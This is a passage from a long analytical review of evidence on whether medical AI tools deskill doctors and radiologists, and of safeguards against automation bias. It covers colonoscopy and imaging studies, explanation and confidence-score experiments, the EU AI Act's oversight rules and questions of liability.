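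But colonoscopies by the same doctor are not independent. On average, each doctor did about 42 without the tool before it arrived and 34 without it afterwards. If a doctor did worse that winter for personal reasons, all 34 would be affected. Every doctor worked in both periods, so lasting differences in skill or care between doctors largely cancel out, but differences in how much each doctor changed do not. The researchers' regression allows each doctor a different general level, but apparently not a different change.

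If the doctors' true changes varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over 19 doctors would add 10/√19, or 2.3 points, of uncertainty. Combined with the first 2.3, that would make the standard error 3.2 points. The interval would then run from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result would no longer clearly differ from zero.

The doctors' adenoma detection rates probably changed by very different amounts. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. At their old rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 65 of their 174 later patients, but they found them in 39. The men's shortfall, calculated the same way, was about 13 patients. So the five women account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. It matters a good deal that the headline figure depends so heavily on so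 few doctors, though their sex is probably irrelevant.

The centres varied too.

| Centre | Before AI | After, tool off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which a centre that has had an unusually good few months returns to its usual rate. That would explain why some centres fell more than others, but not why all four fell, unless all four had been lucky at the same time.

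### Skill, effort, workload or different patients

Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused it. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* notes that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the tool arrived. The count rose from 795 to 1,382, not counting the first 100 at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may hurry and miss things by pulling the camera back too quickly. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took.

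The earlier count may not be complete, though. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies. The paper describes these as all the eligible ones, but it would be a strange coincidence for four independent centres to do almost exactly 200 each. If the researchers stopped collecting at around 200 per centre, we can't infer much about workload from the apparent doubling.

The patients had also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The adjustment for age only distinguishes patients under 60 from those 60 or older. The records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients, so nobody can tell whether patients from the waiting list differed from earlier patients.

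The adenoma counts hint that the patients before and after AI was introduced were different. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If the doctors had been overlooking a fifth of all adenomas, they would also have missed some in patients who had several, and the average would normally have dropped. But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out such a drop.

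The figure hardest to reconcile with the deskilling explanation is the 25.3% detection rate on days when the tool was on. According to a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, this tool raises detection by about 20% in relative terms, so equally skilled doctors seeing the same kind of patients should have reached about 34% with it. Instead, their rate was lower than it had been before without AI. Busier clinics or different patients can explain this, because they would lower detection with or without the tool. A general decline in the doctors' own searching could also explain it, if the tool made up for only part of the loss. Doctors relaxing only when the tool was off cannot, because the rate was low even with the tool on.

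Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, from the same figures, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group use the tool on other days and so do worse without it than they once did. A very large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), weakens that idea. The health service for US veterans gave AI devices to randomly chosen facilities. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The devices could hardly have deskilled doctors at facilities that hadn't received them, and the benefit was still about five percentage points. The study did not separately measure how doctors did with the device off, so it leaves the question of deskilling open.

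It would also be surprising if someone with 28 years' experience lost a visual skill in three months. The study's colonoscopies work out to about 39 with AI per doctor, although the doctors may also have used AI for screening until the programme stopped. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss the possibility that skills were drifting for some other reason, but it counts just as much against a loss of skill caused by AI.

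The researchers' own explanation is closer to a loss of effort than a loss of skill. They suggest that people who are used to the tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also said doctors may have been putting less effort into their own decisions. Reduced effort would be quicker to reverse because doctors wouldn't have to relearn a skill, but patients treated in the meantime would be affected in much the same way.

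The journal later printed three letters about the study. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay less attention to scanning each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish figures offer little support for it, because the detection rate with the tool on should have gone up if the doctors had been exposing more of the bowel.

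In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about how doctors search. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and infer that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish detection rate leaves out. These flat growths can become cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the effect could well be larger if such growths were counted, since finding them takes more mental effort. They also called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and said the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is real.

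Detection without the tool probably fell at these centres, but changes in workload or patients explain the overall pattern at least as well as deskilling does.

### Japan and Norway find no decline

In a review published in October 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. By then, at least two other groups had looked for deskilling in colonoscopy and reported no decline.

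Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so doctors moved between working with and without it, much as they did in Poland. After exclusions and matching, the researchers compared 2,356 patients in each kind of room. They tracked detection with cumulative sum charts, which hospitals can also use to catch drift. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept up a high rate, and those who started lower showed no clear change.

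This result comes closest to contradicting the Polish one directly, because the doctors were also using AI in their other examinations, and for much longer. But the study covers a single centre and has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors might have improved over the three years anyway, which could mask some loss of skill. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) suggests instead that they may have learned something from the tool and carried it over into their work without it. It also accepts that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and method to support a definite conclusion.

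The reply also responds to Henry and East, who point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers and other advanced growths in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial polyps. High-grade adenomas, for instance, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But the reply also gives the counts, 79 and 72, which are nearly equal for two groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages fit these counts only if they are shares of about 1,720 and 2,400, presumably the numbers of growths found, so much of the gap may exist because AI found more small growths. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without AI and 16 with it. However, these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and Okumura argues that AI makes little difference to detecting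 growths of that size. The two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then with it completely removed, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more, the measure Norway's quality register uses.

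| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Given their original detection rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a later rate of about 23% to 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of up to five percentage points is possible. Three of the six doctors did worse than before and three did better.

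Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have faded. The experienced group's final phase came about four months, on average, after the phase with AI, so a dip in the first few weeks would barely change the group's overall result. A temporary effect would also be consistent with a loss of effort. People who have the tool only on some days may treat the days without it as an exception, then adjust once it is permanently gone.

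There are also more ordinary explanations. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding tiny ones, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas did not fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much and may have had little to lose when it was removed.

A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the colonoscopy evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced doctors, at least after months of using AI. None of them tested doctors who had relied on AI for every patient over many years, which is where hospitals are heading.

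### What is known in radiology and pathology

Radiology has much less of this kind of evidence. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* is the closest in design to the Norwegian study. It starts from 980 chest CT scans that three senior general radiologists had read before their department had AI, and examines how their detection of lung nodules changed after routine AI assistance stopped. Three readers are too few to tell us much about radiologists in general, and even in the Polish study, which had 19 doctors, five of them dominated the result.

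The 107 American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection are a rough parallel to Poland. Without the software, they found a slightly larger share of cancers than the average for all radiologists working without it, so using it regularly in one clinic does not seem to have made them worse at reading mammograms without it in another. This is weak evidence because the clinics differed, and the software was poor enough that radiologists had good reason not to depend on it.

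The pathology reading experiments cannot test for deskilling because they compared the same people with and without AI only a few weeks apart, which is long enough to show deference but too short for a skill to erode. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, and that the concern comes from other kinds of imaging and from theory.

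The effects of withdrawing AI would be easier to study in image reading than in colonoscopy, where no two doctors examine the same bowel under the same conditions. A researcher can show every radiologist the same stored scans, with known outcomes, before a hospital adopts a tool and again a year later. Changes in the waiting list or the suspension of a screening programme would then not affect the mix of cases.

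### Trainees who learn with the tool beside them

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling, because a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided performance to compare with. An editorial about the veterans' study, summarised in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that the tool could act as a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until they have to work without it.

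The clearest experimental evidence for never-skilling comes from outside medicine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who had to use a programming library new to them. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI.

Because the AI was randomly assigned, this study is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish before-and-after comparison. But it covered only one short task, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so we don't know whether the AI group would have caught up within a month. The engineers could also skip much of the thinking by asking the AI for code. A trainee radiologist still has to look at the image when the AI draws a box on it, which is closer to studying a worked example than to having someone else do the work.

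Medical trainees have sometimes learned more with AI than without it. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images in one of three ways.

| How the residents learned | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| On their own | 38 |
| With computer-aided diagnosis | 52 |
| With an expert, face to face | 54 |

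The software came close to the human teacher, but the groups were too small, probably four residents each, to establish that the two are equally good. The comparison with studying alone is perhaps more relevant, because few hospitals can spare an expert for every trainee.

Results for medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that students who trained with AI became significantly better at spotting hip fractures, especially those who started out weak. In a second trial, on chest X-rays, AI made no significant difference. Students in that trial practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the fracture trial, and 15 seems too few to teach anyone much, with or without AI. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to look for many findings at once.

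These results may not conflict with the engineers' quiz scores. People probably learn well from AI when they attempt an answer before it shows them what they got wrong, and badly when it gives them the answer first. The trials also differ in subject and length, so this is a guess.

Some studies presented as evidence on learning measure how well people perform with AI help. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues asked eight radiology residents to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. The residents had no AI for 50 of the images, AI on request for another 50 and AI always on screen for the rest. When they had the choice, they asked for it 70% of the time. With AI, they made smaller errors, and a measure of how closely they agreed with each other rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The researchers call this "upskilling", but it shows only that residents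 score better with a good tool. They also describe the residents' ability to reject the AI's larger errors as resilience to deskilling. That ability matters for control, but measuring it tests for automation bias, not deskilling. To find out whether the residents had learned anything, researchers would have to test them later on new X-rays with the AI off.

The Norwegian study did take the tool away from less experienced doctors. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after removal. These totals, which imply that they kept more than half of the gain, may be misleading because three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four went from 37.5% before AI to 44.5% with it, then to 38.8% after removal. Adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, but not for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues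 estimated that the odds of detection after removal were 1.03 times the original odds (interval 0.79 to 1.34). So the tool helped these doctors while it was on, but they seem to have learned very little from it.

The AI doesn't seem to have harmed the seven doctors' skills either, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The final phase came about 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage would often improve with practice over that time, so the lack of change might mean that AI slowed their learning. We can't tell without a similar group who never used the tool. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had learned the basics without AI.

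Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with AI from the start with doctors who had trained in the usual way. Those trained with AI later did better on quality measures in their independent colonoscopies. This is the most direct evidence against never-skilling in colonoscopy, but it comes from a retrospective study of six doctors, so one talented trainee in the AI group could have produced the result.

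### Clinicians' fears

Many doctors expect AI to weaken skills. In a survey linked to the veterans' study, some respondents worried about over-reliance and about new doctors not learning to detect polyps, the limbic reports. Half also said the devices raised too many false alarms, which suggests at least some were still judging for themselves what the software marked. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of lung specialists, who use AI to find nodules and steer instruments through the airways.

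Hospitals can use such surveys to learn whether their staff would welcome some practice without AI, but the surveys are poor evidence that skills are declining. Doctors who have read about the Polish study will be worried, and those whose own skill has slipped may not have noticed, as happened with the accountants who had relied on their asset software for seven years. Mori told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm deskilling, but that people who use AI tools should know they risk losing some of their skills.

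### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in an order set by chance. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will carry that loss into their period without it, which will distort the comparison. Randomising whole hospitals, with some getting the tool now and others in two years, would give a cleaner comparison. The veterans' study has already shown that a health service can do this.

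Both groups of hospitals would then need regular periods without AI. If the 42 veterans' facilities with devices had turned them off in randomly chosen weeks, researchers could have compared unaided detection by their doctors with detection by doctors at the 97 other facilities over the same months. A change in patients or workload across the whole service would affect both groups and cancel out.

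The trial would also have to separate skill from effort. That requires an announced test, where doctors know they are being watched and try their best, and a measure of their ordinary work without the tool, along with some record of effort, such as how long they take.

| If the cause is | Announced test without AI | Ordinary work without AI | After months with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse than at hospitals without AI | Worse than at hospitals without AI | Slow recovery, if any |
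| Less effort | About the same | Worse, and perhaps quicker | Fast recovery |
| Patients or workload | About the same | Worse at both groups of hospitals | Depends on the patients and workload |

The main obstacle to a trial is the size it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group if their results were independent. If each doctor contributes 100, and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between doctors, that number grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or almost six, to nearly 4,900 colonoscopies from about 49 doctors in each group. Testing every doctor before the tool arrives would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot, but randomising hospitals would raise it because doctors at the same hospital tend to have similar results.

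In radiology, the announced test could be a set of stored cases, and to measure ordinary work, the researchers could slip old scans with known outcomes into the daily list. Those cases should include cancers that the tool misses, because a radiologist's average score could stay the same even as they got worse at finding the cancers for which the hospital needs a human reader.

A separate trial should compare three groups of trainees. One would learn without AI, one with the AI's answer always on screen, and one with the AI's answer shown only after they have given their own. All three would take the same tests without AI at the end of training and again a year later. The later test matters because people who learn with more help often do well at first, but their ability to overrule a tool depends on the skill they still have when they work alone.

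## Tests of safeguards: what keeps readers independent of the tool

To stay in control of a tool, a reader must notice its errors, be free to overrule it and keep enough skill to work alone. Proposed safeguards differ in which of these they protect. Researchers have tested some safeguards, such as explanations, quite thoroughly, but have hardly tested others, such as regular work without AI.

### Judging first, then seeing the AI

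When readers must record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, they have to examine the whole image unaided. This should help them notice what the AI missed, and it also gives them practice. The evidence so far suggests that this safeguard has a modest effect, although Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, calls it one of the "most powerful workflow interventions".

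In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the output together with the image. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after own answer |
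|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (less disputed findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (less disputed findings) | 62% | 66% |

The AI's display provides a cleaner sign of deference. It put a red triangle next to any finding it rated at 60% confidence or more. Findings just below and just above that cutoff should look much the same on the X-ray. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

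The radiologists who answered first also rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They changed only 70 of 10,560, and kept their own in about 95% of disagreements. Judging from the overall accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The safeguard therefore made readers more independent partly by making them reject correct advice.

By contrast, radiologists in the German screening programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied accepted about half of the alerts that appeared after their own reading. Those alerts concerned only the most suspicious examinations, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 AI answers to check on every image. Advice shown after a radiologist's own reading probably works better when it is infrequent.

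Fogliato and colleagues ran a small experiment and balanced the two groups by experience instead of assigning people purely at random. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, the order made almost no difference.

The effect on reading time is uncertain. The veterinary radiologists averaged just over three minutes per image in both groups. In the meta-analysis *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reading CT scans for lung nodules took 78 seconds longer per case when radiologists saw the AI's marks after their own reading, and 11 seconds less when they saw them from the start. Neither difference is statistically significant.

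Designers can also delay the AI's answer or show it only on request. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but slowed decisions. Hiding the output completely can be hard. In the German programme, radiologists could see the "normal" tags before opening an image, and the software had a tab that lined up the tagged examinations for faster reading.

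### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are supposed to help readers notice errors by showing how the AI reached its answer, for instance with a coloured map of the areas that influenced it most. Casu argues that a recommendation with visible reasoning is harder to accept passively. Experiments give this claim little support. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. It improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

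One study in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding a simple explanation to the AI's advice did not move the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors any further towards that advice. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not predict whether they changed their prescriptions.

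The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment on whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. A reasonably good AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The researchers also built biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models cut accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations did not restore it, even though the explanations were coloured maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

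In that experiment, clinicians missed the fault even though the explanation exposed it. An explanation can also be accurate when the conclusion is wrong, as when an AI correctly describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that correct explanations mislead people into accepting an AI's wrong answers.

The format of a tool's output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model, so the results may not carry over to narrow tools.

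| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of five diagnoses backfired, which is surprising because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps the list made radiologists feel that the model had already considered the alternatives.

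It's less clear that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong answers about as often when the model gave its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the gain came from better advice. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong.

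A tool can explain its result more simply by drawing a box around the suspicious area. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed five radiologists 90 chest X-rays with invented AI results, 12 of them wrong, including four that called a cancer normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these four cancers unaided, 33.0% when each image was labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", and 20.7% when the images labelled abnormal also had a box.

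The four images had no boxes, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved readers effort and left them more attention for images that the AI called normal. But five readers and four cancers give only 20 readings per condition, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last.

A confidence score can also warn readers about a doubtful answer. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study of throat biopsies, less experienced pathologists followed wrong outputs despite low scores. A more prominent display worked better in the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also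 saw the model's general accuracy, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the better results for any safeguard, but it may not show that the doctors became more independent. The traffic light came from three other language models, so doctors who followed it had partly replaced reliance on one model with reliance on others. The traffic light would fail whenever those models made the same mistake as the first.

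Explanations and scores seem to add little to the time readers take. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound took 17.2 seconds per image with the AI's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with the estimate and an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Warnings and training

Warning readers about automation bias is easy and adds no time to the reading, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that it seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. All the doctors in the traffic-light trial had already received AI training, and the display still improved their scores.

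A specific reminder may work better than a general warning. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers of mammograms corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader's marks came from an AI, compared with 13.6% when the source was hidden. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to readers rejecting false alarms, so the reminder may help less with missed cancers.

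Training could also include practice on cases where the AI is wrong. Casu recommends this, as does *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, which adds a "time-out" whenever the AI's output conflicts with what the doctor sees at the bedside. Neither tested whether such training makes readers better at catching errors in their daily work.

### Practice without AI, and planted cases

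Regular work without AI is the most direct way to protect a reader's ability to do the task alone. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills, but no trial seems to have compared doctors who have scheduled AI-free sessions with those who don't. The colonoscopy studies are only indirect evidence, and their results conflict.

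The drawbacks of sessions without AI are easier to estimate. AI reduced the number of readings by 44% in the MASAI trial. If one session in ten went back to double reading without AI, that reduction would shrink to about 40%. Readers would also find fewer cancers in those sessions, since readers in MASAI found about 1.4 fewer per 1,000 women without AI. A hospital can avoid most of that loss by having readers judge each image unaided and then showing them the AI's output before anyone decides about the patient.

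A hospital can also plant old images with known outcomes in the daily list. Readers then learn within a day whether they missed something, which they don't in ordinary screening. If the list included 20 cancers that the tool had failed to flag, a drop in detection like the one in Taib and colleagues' experiment would usually be noticeable in a single reader.

Reading twenty planted images takes less than half an hour at screening speed. The administrative work is harder, since the hospital has to keep the images out of real patients' records and stop anyone from recalling a woman who had treatment years ago. Separate tests such as the PERFORMS sets are easier to run, but readers know they are being tested. No one seems to have tested whether planted cases make readers more careful with the rest of the list.

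### A second reader

A second reader can catch an error that the first reader accepted from the tool. This protects the patient but doesn't restore the first reader's ability, and it works best if the second reader judges the case independently. In the experiment with disclosed and hidden sources, second readers saw the first reader's marks. They found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader, human or AI, had missed it. They did better with false alarms, clearing 193 of 394.

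Using AI as the first reader also made the final decisions less accurate (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist read first). The second readers were more sceptical of the AI, but their scepticism did not offset its many false alarms.

In one arrangement that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists and reads independently. The other radiologist reads every image without seeing the AI's output, and so keeps practising and has no AI score to defer to. A person still has to resolve disagreements and could defer to the AI at that stage, but the radiologist's first judgement is already on record by then.

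### Article 14 and its new date

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under Article 26, hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

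Article 14 therefore covers a reader's ability to notice errors and freedom to overrule the tool. It does not mention the ability to do the task without the tool. The closest provision is Article 26's requirement for competence.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, though they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would have made the start date depend on a later event. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament says the delay allows time to prepare standards and support measures.

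Some medical software may have to comply sooner. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, some devices may fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the deadline is now 2 December 2027. Tools on the market before their deadline can remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also clarifies which systems qualify for this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

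In March 2026, Parliament voted to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The final text did not move them, so they remain subject to Article 14.

### American device rules

American device law has no direct equivalent of Article 14. The closest provision, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, defines which software counts as a medical device. Software that advises doctors can avoid device regulation only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so a mammogram tool is still a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews whether it is safe and effective for its stated purpose.

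The FDA has also asked developers to make an AI's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan account. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment directly challenges that approach, because clinicians could see what the biased models based their predictions on and still followed them. The American approach relies on a remedy that has mostly failed in tests, while the European rule names the bias and leaves suppliers to find a remedy.

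### Who gets the blame

Critics of oversight duties argue that they can make a person responsible for errors that nobody could realistically catch. A radiologist may read thousands of low-scoring examinations for each cancer among them. If a woman whose cancer was missed later sues, a qualified doctor is on record as having made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Five radiology societies accept the factual premise in their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, which says that automation bias can harm readers' "ability to exercise oversight."

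Fear of blame could also make readers defer more. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in others that the hospital would delete it. When the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan in 86.0% of readings if the result would stay on file and 80.5% if it would not. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on record.

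The difference is only about two readings in 40, and the radiologists knew that nobody could sue them. Still, it suggests that deleting the AI's results might free readers to disagree, but a hospital needs those results to check whether its readers catch errors. Keeping them in a separate quality log might help, if courts do not treat the log like the patient's file.

Defenders of the law can reply that the radiologist shares responsibility with the supplier and the hospital. Article 14 mainly requires the supplier to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the hospital to choose and support the overseer. Abolishing the oversight duty would also remove a check that sometimes works. Danish radiologists, for example, found 14 cancers among examinations that the AI had scored as low risk.

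This reply is persuasive only if someone checks that oversight works in practice. A supplier might try to satisfy the requirement about automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, and the evidence on warnings suggests this would change very little. The objection would be much weaker if suppliers had to show that ordinary readers, working at their usual speed, catch a reasonable share of the tool's errors. If readers fail such a test, responsibility for those errors should move to whoever chose to rely on the readers to catch them.

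### The price of independence

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, and most of the stronger safeguards use up some of the time saved. AI does not always save time in the first place. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, AI cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 seconds to 122 with AI, and a senior's from 89 to 103.

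Data from the German programme allow a rough estimate of how much time more careful reading might take. Radiologists typically spent 14 seconds less on examinations that the AI had tagged normal than on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Adding 14 seconds to each of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group would take about 600 hours with one reader per examination, or 1,200 with two. If the tags did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, and the extra time allowed them to find all 16, each would take between 38 and 75 hours to find. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use those hours for other work.

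The conflict is milder where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If an AI replaces one of them and the other reads without seeing its output, the programme saves up to half of its readings and still has an independent human judgement for every woman, although resolving disagreements takes up some of the saved time. American radiologists usually read alone, so a tool can save reading time only if they spend less time looking at the images.

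## What the evidence implies for overseeing more capable AI

A mammography tool answers one question about one image. More capable AI systems can work on almost any subject and take many steps before a person looks at the result. They also outperform the people who oversee them on some tasks.

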